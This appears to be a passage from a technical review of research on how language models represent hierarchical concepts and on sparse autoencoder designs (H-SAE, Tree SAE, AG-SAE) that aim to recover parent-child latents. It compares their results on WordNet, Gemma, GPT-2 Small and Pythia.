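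The right angle follows from this definition. Take the mammal vector minus the animal vector. Adding this difference moves probability from other animals to mammals, which is a choice among animals, and the animal vector must not affect such choices. In the inner product that Park and colleagues use, vectors for concepts that can vary without affecting each other are at right angles, so

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

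The mammal vector is thus the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it, and the bird vector is the animal vector plus a different perpendicular vector. The vectors for sibling concepts such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which is perpendicular to the animal vector. If every possible split of probability among k siblings has a corresponding activation vector, the polytope is a simplex (a triangle for three siblings, a tetrahedron for four) and has k − 1 dimensions.

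Park and colleagues measure these angles after whitening, a transformation that rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Without whitening, the predicted right angles did not appear.

### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Park and colleagues used every entry that, together with its descendants, had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B (an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B). This gave 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated a vector for each concept from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that a member of the concept should score 1 and a non-member 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also averaged about 0.

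They also calculated how adding the contrast between two general concepts to the activation changes the log odds between words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in log odds for that contrast | Change for a contrast one level down |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal to reptile: −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal to food: 0.4 ± 1.5 |
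| scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete to player: −0.2 ± 1.1 |

On average, the lower contrast hardly changes, as the theory predicts, but the spread is large. A standard deviation of 1.2 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically change by a factor of about three, in either direction. This test is also weaker than the held-out one, because the researchers estimated these vectors from all the words, including those in the table's averages.

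To test for the right angle, they subtracted each parent vector from its child vector and computed the cosine between the difference and the parent vector. The cosines were near zero across the noun hierarchy, and results for Llama 3 8B were similar. Almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space of 2,048 dimensions, but that alone does not explain the result. If child and parent vectors were unrelated and equally long, subtracting the parent would make the cosine about −0.7. The cosine is zero only if the child vector's projection onto the parent vector equals the parent vector. When they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines were far from zero.

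### The same geometry in meaningless categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such results are nearly automatic. When they ran Park and colleagues' code on other word lists, the directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, produced the same right angles and polytopes. So did a random, untrained set of output vectors.

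They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions, where whitening can make all six output vectors perpendicular to each other. Declare that tokens a, b and c belong to an invented category and that a alone belongs to an invented subcategory. If each category's vector is the average of its members, the parent vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the child vector is a. The parent's dot product with the child is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so the child minus the parent is perpendicular to the parent. Any invented nesting passes. (The critics' own example adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, in which case this particular relation fails, but averaging is what Park and colleagues' definition implies.)

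Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all of its output vectors perpendicular. But the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.02, which is close enough to zero for the argument to hold approximately. The polytope result is even weaker evidence, because any four random points in 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron.

Park and colleagues do not name these critics in the later version of their paper, published at a 2025 conference, but their controls address part of the objection. Shuffling the output vectors turns every category into a nonsense category, yet the right angles remained. Park and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between word lists, since a parent's list includes all of its child's words. They then estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words, so that a child's sample was no longer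 a subset of its parent's. The cosine stayed near zero with the real output vectors but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. Simple averages of random vectors behave similarly, with an expected cosine of about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child.

The real vectors pass this control because the words of a WordNet class share a component, so the estimate depends little on which 70% of them is used. The held-out words are also evidence of this component, as is the similarity between sibling concepts such as mammal and bird, which disappeared after shuffling. The shared component is real, although the critics are right that little can be learned about a model from right angles and polytopes alone.

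### Word statistics as the cause

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the shared component to how often words appear near each other. They started with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it. Words that are close in WordNet occur together more often than chance predicts, and this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them:

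f(d) = 1.97 × e^(−1.235d)

A word and its parent (d = 1) get 0.57, two siblings get 0.17, and a bird and a flower, four steps apart, get 0.01.

Nava and Wyart proved that if co-occurrence depends only on this distance, the main directions of variation among the vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. In their seven-word example, "organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" are at the bottom. The first direction has the same sign for every word. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. In thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, the leading directions of both word2vec's vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did.

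Nava and Wyart then applied Park and colleagues' cosine test to artificial vectors built from the formula alone. The child's refinement was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, though not exactly, even without noise. The test therefore cannot distinguish a mechanism specific to hierarchies from ordinary word statistics. The theory covers word2vec, and nobody has yet derived its match with Gemma from how language models train. Nava and Wyart also left words with more than one meaning out of their study.

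The origin of the shared component may not matter for training an SAE, because a parent latent can represent the component as long as all animal words have it. The origin matters more for interpretation, because a neat tree of latents would not show that the model reasons using categories. Except for the first, the main directions are contrasts, for example positive for animals and negative for plants. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs separate latents for the two sides.

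### Evidence from the middle layers

Park and colleagues' method works only at the final layer, and they call the geometry of the internal layers, where researchers usually train SAEs, an open question. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the internal layers using chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. For each level of each domain, they estimated a linear map from a child's activation vector to its parent's, then inverted it to get one direction per parent. They predicted a new child's parent by choosing the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

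They tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organisations. Subtracting the direction for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and adding the one for "part of Germany" is meant to make the model place Paris in Germany. Such edits worked in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. These figures cover only facts the model already answered correctly.

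The middle layers therefore contain information about the hierarchy, and the model uses it. The method does not show that a child's vector contains its parent's vector, because it uses a separate map for each level. The predictions for different levels can also contradict each other. For the Chinese city of Leping, the maps predicted India, Eastern Asia and Asia, although India is not in Eastern Asia.

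### Finding parents and children in a dictionary

Even if a model does store concepts hierarchically, a trained SAE is a flat list of latents. The blocks of a Matryoshka SAE give a rough order, but not which later latent refines which earlier one. Researchers usually look for pairs by comparing when the latents fire. Activation coverage is the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires:

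coverage = tokens where both fire / tokens where the child fires

If a latent for "Monday" fires on 100 tokens and a latent for time fires on 95 of them, the coverage is 0.95. A researcher with a threshold of 0.9 would call the "Monday" latent a child of the time latent.

Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced and Bussmann and colleagues adapted, is closely related to coverage. It is the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations on only the tokens where the child fires. If activations count only as on or off, it equals the square root of the coverage, so both measures rank candidate parents in the same order.

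Both measures consider only the child's tokens, so a latent that is always on would be a perfect parent of every other latent. Cao and colleagues found a case close to this in a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, where one latent fired on about 20% of tokens. Its decoder direction was close to the first principal component of the activations, and they could not identify a meaning from its tokens. Most of the interpretable latents they checked against it had perfect coverage, so the measure made it their parent. Some of this coverage may result from their design, which lets an assigned child fire only when its parent does.

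In their second case the parent latent does have a clear meaning: it fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". By coverage, it has three children. Two fire in more specific time contexts, one of them on "Monday". The third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". It counts as a child because the time latent is also weakly active on those party names, and coverage includes any activation above zero.

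Cao and colleagues tried four versions of masked cosine similarity, and giving more weight to strong activations did not help. The version that used only whether each latent was on or off found the most good pairs, and the version that used activation strength scaled by each latent's maximum found the fewest.

### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition, which uses the decoder directions. Let d* be the true direction of the child's concept, d_c the child latent's decoder direction and d_p the parent's, all of length one. The score is

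min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

The score is high only if both latents help rebuild the child's concept. Because d* is unknown, it is estimated by training a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all others. In practice, a pair passes if both latents' decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe.

The party-name latent fails this test, because the time direction has little in common with its probe. The dense latent also fails, ranking only within the top 20,000 of 24,576 latents when measured against the probes of its ten best-covered children.

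The reconstruction condition alone is not sufficient. For the "Monday" latent, a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with the probe than the time latent did, so coverage is needed to rule out the prefix latent.

The test can also reject true parents. In the worked example, the amount of c in the input identifies the child's tokens perfectly, because c occurs nowhere else. A least-squares probe would therefore return c, and the parent latent, with direction p, would score zero although p and c are a genuine pair. Similarly, Cao and colleagues decided against using the child latent's encoder as d* because it tends to be nearly perpendicular to the parent. In a language model, where directions overlap, a probe can benefit from including some of the parent's direction, which would explain why genuine parents often pass. But the score depends on how the probe is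 trained and on how many of the comparison tokens contain the parent without the child.

In a larger test, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 frequently firing parents per dictionary and checked their children. Their own Tree SAE had far more passing pairs than Matryoshka, TopK or matching pursuit SAEs, but the test favors the Tree SAE because its training loss pushes towards the reconstruction condition. In ordinary TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage also passed more often, so coverage carries some information.

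Pairs with perfect coverage had decoder directions at nearly right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. This resembles the geometry Park and colleagues describe, but it is weak evidence of a hierarchy, as Golechha and colleagues' argument suggests. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions also have a small average absolute cosine, about 0.029.

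### Word families in Pythia

In the HiPACE study, Zhang and colleagues start from WordNet, which avoids a search for pairs. They use "absorption" to mean that children such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a single latent for their shared direction, fruit, so the specific latents disappear. This is nearly the opposite of the usual sense, from Chanin and colleagues, in which the general latent fails. The lower absorption found in Matryoshka SAEs is in the usual sense, so it is not evidence about this kind of collapse.

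The theory predicts that collapse happens more readily when children differ little from their shared direction. In a simulation that compared the two strategies exactly, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. Trained TopK SAEs fit the prediction less closely, matching it to within one step of the sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings.

For the test on a real model, they used TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. They preregistered the prediction that the share of a family's words on which the same latent was strongest would fall as the estimated threshold rose, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower. The observed correlation was +0.41, and a planned repeat on the larger Pythia-410M gave +0.49. Family size explained much of the mismatch, because the lowest possible share is one in four for a family of four words but one in ten for a family of ten.

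They then used 50 families to develop another measure, the gap between how well the dictionary's directions match the family's shared direction and how well they match the individual children. After fixing every choice, they tested the measure on families they had not used. Its correlation with the estimated threshold, controlling for family size, was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, in the predicted direction. Groups filled with children from other families did not reproduce these values.

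This is better evidence than testing a measure on the same words used to choose it, but it has gaps. The two layers use different definitions of the shared direction, selected on the first 50 families. When Zhang and colleagues applied the layer-6 definition to layer 11, it did not distinguish real families from mixed ones. The mixed families were also not matched to the real ones for word frequency or for similarity of spelling and meaning.

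The study also does not show that the parent has its own representation. Adding the family's shared direction at layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent's name by a median of 0.052 in log odds. Adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount, while random directions had almost no effect. The family as a whole affects the output, but the experiment cannot separate the parent's effect from its children's.

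### Structures other than a tree

Much of the evidence comes from data that researchers had already reduced to trees, in which each concept has only one parent. WordNet lists dog under both carnivore and domestic animal. When a concept has several parents, Park and colleagues pick one for their tests, and Nava and Wyart keep the one that gives the longest chain. Each entry in Sakata and colleagues' data has a single parent. These experiments therefore could not have found that a model represents a concept under several parents rather than one.

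Park and colleagues' theorem requires only that one set of words lies inside another, so it applies even when concepts do not form a tree. The dog vector should therefore contain both the carnivore vector and the domestic-animal vector. A Matryoshka SAE can represent this because any number of early latents can fire together with a later one, but a design that gives every latent exactly one parent cannot fully represent it.

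Some concepts have no hierarchical order. "Man", "woman", "king" and "queen" vary in gender and royalty, and neither attribute is more general than the other. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found groups like this forming parallelograms among SAE decoder directions. A tree would have to put one attribute first and repeat the other below each of its values. For the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, that takes 110 latents instead of 20. In Park and colleagues' theory, independent attributes such as gender and language are also perpendicular, so one cannot tell from a right angle between two directions whether one concept refines the other or the two are unrelated.

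Correlation can also look like hierarchy. An SAE learns only from which features occur together in its training text. If one feature happens to appear there only alongside another, the SAE cannot distinguish that coincidence from a relation in meaning. The false pair would still look like a hierarchy if coverage were measured on the same text. Measuring coverage on a different kind of text would expose some false pairs, because features linked only by topic may appear separately there, while a feature for Labradors should still appear with the one for dogs.

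The most basic assumption is that each concept has one direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that every activation rule limits the shape of the region where a latent can fire, and therefore which concepts it can isolate.

| Activation rule | Where a latent can fire | Concepts not linearly separable | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
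| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | missed | handled |
| TopK | within a range of angles | handled to some extent | missed, because L0 is the same for every input |

By this analysis, the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 would miss a concept that depends on a vector's length being within a certain range, since no flat boundary encloses such a range. Nesting the dictionary does not remove this limit, because it changes the loss but not the activation rule. Hindupur and colleagues also classify hierarchical categories as not linearly separable. This fits poorly with Park and colleagues' held-out test, in which one direction per concept separated members from random words, at least at the final layer.

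*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can cover a concept that varies continuously. The dictionary's latents can be directions that together span the region the concept occupies, or points placed along that region. In the second case, neighbouring latents are not parents or children of each other.

The days of the week show how a hierarchy can hold at one level and fail at the next. In Park and colleagues' account, if a model can adjust the probabilities of the seven days freely, the days form a six-dimensional simplex. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models instead place the days on a two-dimensional circle. On a circle, moving the activation towards Tuesday also makes Monday and Wednesday more probable relative to Friday, so no refinement affects Tuesday alone. A latent for days of the week in general would still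 make sense if the circle's centre lies away from the origin, because all seven points would then share a component in the direction of the centre.

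## Can parent and child concepts be built into the dictionary?

Matryoshka training orders latents but doesn't assign them parents, and searching for parent-child pairs afterwards can turn up false ones. Since 2025, several designs have built the links into the SAE, so that each child latent has an assigned parent during training. The idea is older than SAEs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* notes that Jenatton and colleagues had already imposed a tree on the units of a sparse code by changing the penalty term.

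### A small dictionary for each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the refinements that turn "dog" into particular breeds share a small subspace. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, has a top level of ordinary latents, each of which owns a small dictionary of children. It processes an activation vector x in five steps:

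1. The top-level encoder computes an activation for every parent, and TopK keeps the k largest.
2. For each active parent j, a matrix Vⱼ compresses x to a few numbers (4 or 8 in the published runs).
3. A tiny SAE, gⱼ, computes the activations of that parent's 16 or 64 children from these numbers and keeps only the largest.
4. A second matrix, Uⱼ, maps the surviving child's contribution back to the full activation space.
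5. The decoder adds up the contributions of all active parents and their children.

In one line, this is

x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼgⱼ(Vⱼx)), summed over the k active parents j

where zⱼ is the parent's activation and dⱼ its decoder direction. The children of a silent parent do not run at all. The training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂ₜₒₚ‖² + two small penalties

where x̂ₜₒₚ is the reconstruction from the parents alone. Without the second term, a parent could become a mere switch for its children. The term resembles the short-prefix error in a Matryoshka loss, with a tenth of the weight. One of the penalties pushes each parent's encoder direction to a right angle with the other parents' decoder directions, and the other is an L1 penalty. When Muchane and colleagues removed the penalties in a small test on Gemma 2 2B's output vectors, the latents looked just as meaningful. They kept the right-angle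 penalty mostly because it leaves few latents dead.

The child dictionaries add little computation because only those of active parents run. With 16,384 parents and activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per token. For 32 active parents and a four-dimensional subspace, compression and expansion add about 0.6 million, or 1.6%. The dictionary gains 262,144 children. An ordinary SAE with the same total number of latents would need about 640 million multiplications. Memory grows more, because every parent has its own matrices Uⱼ and Vⱼ whether it fires or not. The weights take up about five times as much space as those of the top level alone.

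The small subspace limits what a family of children can represent. In Park and colleagues' theory, four dimensions have room for only five siblings whose probabilities can vary freely, so a family of 16 has to overlap. The overlap does less harm when only one child can fire at a time, but some inputs need more than one. If "dog" has children for breeds and for colours, a black Labrador needs two of them. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a later adaptation that keeps several children for each active parent.

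### What the H-SAE gains

Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It beat an ordinary TopK SAE on variance explained and downstream loss at every width they compared. With 64 children per parent, it matched an ordinary SAE that took four times as much compute.

Part of the H-SAE's gain may come from having more active latents. Both designs kept the 32 strongest top-level latents, but the H-SAE also kept one child for each, so up to 64 latents were active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) compared the designs with the same number of active latents (64) and nearly the same total width (about 6,140), using activations from three image-processing models. The H-SAE left more of the variance unexplained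 than TopK on all three: 11.5% against 11.0%, 26.5% against 20.3%, and 21.7% against 19.2%. The comparison also puts the H-SAE at a disadvantage because it had only 361 parents and so used far less compute. Together, the two studies suggest that the H-SAE provides a large dictionary with little compute but does not make better use of a fixed number of latents.

Muchane and colleagues found less absorption in the H-SAE than in TopK SAEs on the first-letter test, and absorption rose more slowly with width. They did not compare the H-SAE with a Matryoshka SAE.

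They also tested whether the same latents fire on the same content in different languages. They took 1,000 English passages, had a language model translate them into French, Spanish and German, and recorded the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The score is the number of latents that appear in only one of the two sets being compared, so it runs from 0 to 16.

| Language pair | H-SAE | Ordinary SAE |
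|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| English and Spanish | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| English and German | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| French and Spanish | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| French and German | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Spanish and German | 7.5 | 9.3 |

For English and French, a score of 8.4 means that about 3.8 of the eight strongest latents were the same, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary SAE. The improvement is consistent but modest. Translation also changes word order, so the last tokens do not always correspond, which should raise the scores of both designs.

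Some of the learned families are easy to interpret. One parent fires on marriage in general and has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. A parent for airports has children for American airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports. A parent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford. Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, not a kind of Bay Area, so the links can reflect any strong association, not only the one between a general concept and a more specific one.

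In the image experiments, Grandien and colleagues found that many parents stood for a recognisable concept, such as kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most strongly activated a child often had nothing in common. By their measure, parents were usually more specific than their own children, although children should be the more specific. The rule that keeps the strongest child probably contributes, because it selects a child even when none fits. In the test on Gemma 2 2B's output vectors, the selected child's activation was often close to zero for this reason. Tiny activations cannot explain the whole result, though, because the measure gives them little weight. The finding may also be specific to images or to a dictionary with so few parents.

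### A tree that changes during training

Cao and colleagues put parents and children into a single dictionary. Their Tree SAE divides the latents into two or four levels. Each latent has one parent, which can be a latent at any earlier level or an imaginary root that is always on. A gate enforces activation coverage:

f*ᵢ = fᵢ if the parent of latent i is active, and 0 otherwise

The parent must also pass its own gate, so a latent at the fourth level can fire only if all its ancestors fire. Latents attached to the root have no such requirement.

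The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level:

Σ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖², summed over the levels l

where x̂ₗ is the contribution of level l. This is the Matryoshka loss with one prefix per level. The Tree SAE adds the gate and the links, and each level has its own TopK budget. At an L0 of 32, for example, the four levels have budgets of 21, 5, 4 and 2, which Cao and colleagues copied from the averages in a Matryoshka SAE.

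They argue that the gate and the loss together prevent unrelated pairs. Suppose a parent latent and a child latent together reconstruct a single concept with direction d*. Let Sₚ and S꜀ be the cosine similarities of their decoder directions with d*, and assume the two decoder directions are at right angles. An ordinary loss is then 1 − Sₚ² − S꜀², which is zero even if the parent is unrelated to the concept and the child reconstructs it alone. Adding the error after the parent's level makes the loss 2 − 2Sₚ² − S꜀². This equals 1 for the unrelated parent, 0.5 if the two latents share the concept equally, and 0 if the parent represents it alone.

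An unrelated parent therefore increases the loss, but the loss also favours hedging, because it is lowest if the parent takes over the child's concept. In practice a parent fires on many other tokens, which should limit how far it can move towards any one child.

### Assigning children to parents

A fixed tree wastes latents because a child whose parent rarely fires also rarely fires, gets no gradient and dies. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign dead children at intervals, at first every 3,000 training steps. They count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.

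Each possible parent p has a capacity Cₚ, the training loss accumulated over the tokens on which p fires. A high capacity means that the parent fires often or that the SAE reconstructs its tokens badly. If p has k children, each child's share is Cₚ/k. The rule is to choose the allocation that makes the smallest share as large as possible. A simple procedure finds this allocation by assigning each child in turn to the parent where its share would be largest.

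Suppose six children are available for three parents, A, B and C, with capacities of 90, 40 and 12. The table shows what the next child would receive from each parent.

| Child | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Payoff from C | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | 12 | A |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 12 | A |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 12 | B |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 12 | A |
| 5 | 22.5 | 20 | 12 | A |
| 6 | 18 | 20 | 12 | B |

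A ends up with four children at a payoff of 22.5 each, B with two at 20 each, and C with none, so the lowest payoff is 20. If every parent had two children, C's children would have a payoff of only 6 each.

This rule does not take meaning into account. A child learns its concept only after it is assigned a parent, by reducing the error on that parent's tokens. The rule also favors latents that fire on a large share of tokens, because they accumulate loss quickly. The meaningless latent described earlier, which fired on a fifth of all tokens, came from a Tree SAE. Cao and colleagues do require a parent to fire at least once in 50,000 tokens.

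### Results on GPT-2 Small

The main experiment used the GPT-2 Small set-up already described, with 500 million training tokens. The Tree SAE explained more variance and had better downstream loss than both the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. It roughly matched the Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting. On composition, it did slightly worse than the Matryoshka SAEs but much better than TopK. Its latents were about as easy to describe automatically.

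The reconstruction result is surprising, since a gate only removes activations. The gate may help by making the encoder more selective. An ordinary latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, while a gated child fires only where its parent's condition holds as well as its own. The child's encoder can then respond freely to cases where the parent is active, without the child also firing on similar-looking tokens elsewhere.

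The Tree SAE's large lead in valid parent-child pairs came from a test that its loss favors, so comparing pairs within the Tree SAE is a fairer test of the links. Cao and colleagues searched its latents for pairs by activation coverage, ignoring the tree, and then checked the same number of pairs from the tree. The tree's pairs passed the validity test only slightly more often. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the latents were trained, and a researcher could have gotten much of it without using the links. In both the two-level and four-level trees, siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so they usually covered different cases of their parent.

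Cao and colleagues list the high number of dead latents as a limitation and attribute it to the rigid structure. But in a separate run at an L0 of 32, reassignment left almost no latents dead, compared with 8% of one level without it. Different settings probably explain the difference. The separate run applied an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents at every level, whereas the main experiment applied it only to the first level, a choice that improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, the researchers also moved all remaining dead latents to the root, where no gate applied, so part of the final dictionary is not hierarchical.

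### When the gate is wrong

In the worked example, a strict gate rules out the absorbing dictionary if the child latent is attached to the parent latent, because the child can then fire on the input p + c only when the parent also fires. Absorption by other latents is still possible. A latent attached to the root, or a second top-level latent in an H-SAE, can have the direction p + c and fire alone. The top level of an H-SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE in this respect, and only the extra error term on the parents discourages such absorption.

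The gate also checks only whether the parent is on. Suppose that on p + c the parent fires at 0.1 and the child supplies the other 0.9 of p along with c. Coverage is perfect, the reconstruction is exact and L0 is the same as for the faithful dictionary, but the parent's activation is a poor measure of how strongly the concept is present. The error after the parent's level rises from 1 to 1.81. A Tree SAE's loss counts this error in full, while an H-SAE's loss gives it a weight of only 0.1. Grandien and colleagues call this problem soft absorption. In their H-SAEs, parent and child activations were poorly correlated, even though the children never fired without their parents.

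A parent latent that wrongly stays silent causes more error with a gate than without one. If the parent misses p + c in an ungated dictionary, the child can still supply c, and the squared error is 1. With the gate, both are lost and the error is 2. Misses also compound along a branch. If each latent in a four-level chain catches 95% of its cases, and the misses are independent, the last one fires in about 81% of the cases it should. Training cannot correct this directly, because an on-off gate passes no gradient from the silenced child's error to the parent. Cao and colleagues suggest a soft gate, which would weaken a child's activation instead of removing it, but they did not test one.

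When a concept has two parents, gating it on only one causes errors if the concept can occur without that parent. Dog always occurs with both carnivore and domestic animal, so gating it on either one does no harm to the activations. The latents for both general concepts can still fire, and the tree merely lacks a link. But a latent for legal terms might belong with court reports and also with business contracts. If 60% of its cases are in court reports and it is gated on the court reports latent, it will miss the other 40%. The dictionary then needs a second copy under the contracts latent, which is splitting again, this time because of the architecture. An H-SAE has the same problem, because no two parents share a child.

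### Links without a gate

Other designs use the links as a training signal and let every latent fire freely. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each one reconstructs the input alone, and each latent below the top level can have one parent in the next smaller SAE. For every family, an extra loss compares the parent's contribution with the combined contribution of its children:

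0.01 × ‖parent − sum of children‖²

During training, the program also swaps parents for the sum of their children at a rate of 5%, so that the two have to be interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, it assigns each latent the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which get no parent. The result is a partial forest of separate trees.

This design allows feature splitting and links each general latent to the more specific latents it splits into. The general latent can be missing from the largest SAE as long as a smaller one has it. One learned tree starts with science, technology and research, continues with scientific disciplines, and ends with separate latents for the word "science" and for names such as "biology". A parent and its children represent the same content at different levels of detail, so a researcher chooses one level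 instead of reading them together.

In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren divide the latents into five groups but don't designate any latent as the parent of another. They lower the sparsity penalty by a constant factor from each group to the next, hoping to separate broad concepts from specific ones. In image tests by Grandien and colleagues, this design did no better than TopK and often slightly worse.

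### Letting the data choose the number of parents

The adaptive graph SAE, or AG-SAE, allows a latent to have no parent, one or several. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, alternate between finding the links and retraining the dictionary. For each child, they consider whole sets of parents. A set has to be active on most of the child's tokens, and the child has to improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve. The set also needs a high support score,

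support = 1 − E‖child − sum of parents‖² / E‖child‖²

where "child" and "parents" stand for the latents' contributions to the reconstruction and E is the average over tokens on which the child fires. It must beat every smaller set within it and every rival set of the same size.

Under the support score, the method recognises a parent only if the child's direction already contains some of the parent's. In the faithful dictionary of the worked example, the child contributes c and the parent contributes p, which gives a support of −1. Having no parent scores 0, so the method would reject this true pair. In the dictionary halfway to absorption, the child contributes c + 0.5p and the parent 0.5p, so the support is 0.2 and the pair would be accepted. Directions overlap in a language model, so many real pairs may still pass.

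Once AG-SAE has linked a parent and child, it moves the parent's share from the child back to the parent. In the halfway dictionary, the parent's activation on p + c would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the child's direction would become c, with no change to the reconstruction. This reverses the path Chanin and colleagues described from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one. One such update to a trained ordinary SAE lowered its absorption score from 0.42 to 0.28 and left variance explained and L0 almost unchanged. A complete repair would also remove the overlap that supports the link.

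To test the links, Shen and colleagues built artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every parent set. The Tree SAE and the forest from Luo and colleagues each found two of the eight single parents and, by construction, none of the pairs. The ordinary SAE learned all 24 features correctly, so this data set tests whether a method recovers links but is a weak test of absorption.

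They then retrained the rival designs on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. A language model judged whether each parent-child link made sense, without knowing which design it came from. Two more tests checked whether the link held on new text and whether the child added anything to its parents.

| Design | L0 | Absorption | Single-parent links that made sense | All links passing the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
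| Ordinary SAE, links found afterwards | 50 | 0.51 | 69% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, best-matching parent | 50 | 0.13 | 24% | 22% |
| Tree SAE | 41 | 0.05 | 23% | 19% |
| Luo and colleagues' forest | 50 | 0.10 | 57% | 51% |
| AG-SAE | 50 | 0.09 | 77% | 70% |

The Tree SAE's low absorption comes partly from its lower L0. Its links fared worst, which contradicts the results on GPT-2 Small, where the same design had the most valid pairs. Cao and colleagues found that different auxiliary-loss settings can help on Gemma 2 2B, so the retrained version may not be at its best. The Matryoshka SAE may also be at a disadvantage, because the search for its pairs used masked cosine similarity, partly in the scaled version that did worst in Cao and colleagues' comparison. The two tests that use activations may favor AG-SAE, because they resemble the criteria it uses to pick its links.

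The language model's verdicts were not used to pick links, so they are the most useful column for comparing designs. By that measure, an ordinary SAE with a careful search afterwards did better than both designs with a built-in tree. The same SAE had by far the worst absorption, so good links don't guarantee intact parent latents.

Shen and colleagues also compared how well the latents could be used to change the model's output. For each of the 26 letters, they took the latent that best matched "starts with this letter" and added it to the activations or removed it. Adding an AG-SAE latent raised the score of the right answer by 4.8 on average, compared with 4.2 for an ordinary SAE, and removing it lowered the score by 3.9, compared with 3.2. Any design that reduces absorption might show a similar gain, and the test did not include a Matryoshka SAE.

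Their main example of a latent with several parents is one for the party who appeals a court ruling. Its three parents fire on appeals in court, on the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on the names for parties to a lawsuit. All three were active on 442 of the child's 484 tokens, and the child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three fired. The child is almost exactly the overlap of its parents, and adding it reduced the reconstruction error on those tokens by only about 6% of the activations' squared length, so it is hard to tell apart from a merged latent such as "red triangle".

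In the finished AG-SAE, 65% of the latents had neither a parent nor a child. 23% had a parent, and about a quarter of those had more than one. In Luo and colleagues' forest, 80% of the latents below the top level have a parent, because the method sets that share in advance.

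## Can choosing latents one at a time recover a hierarchy?

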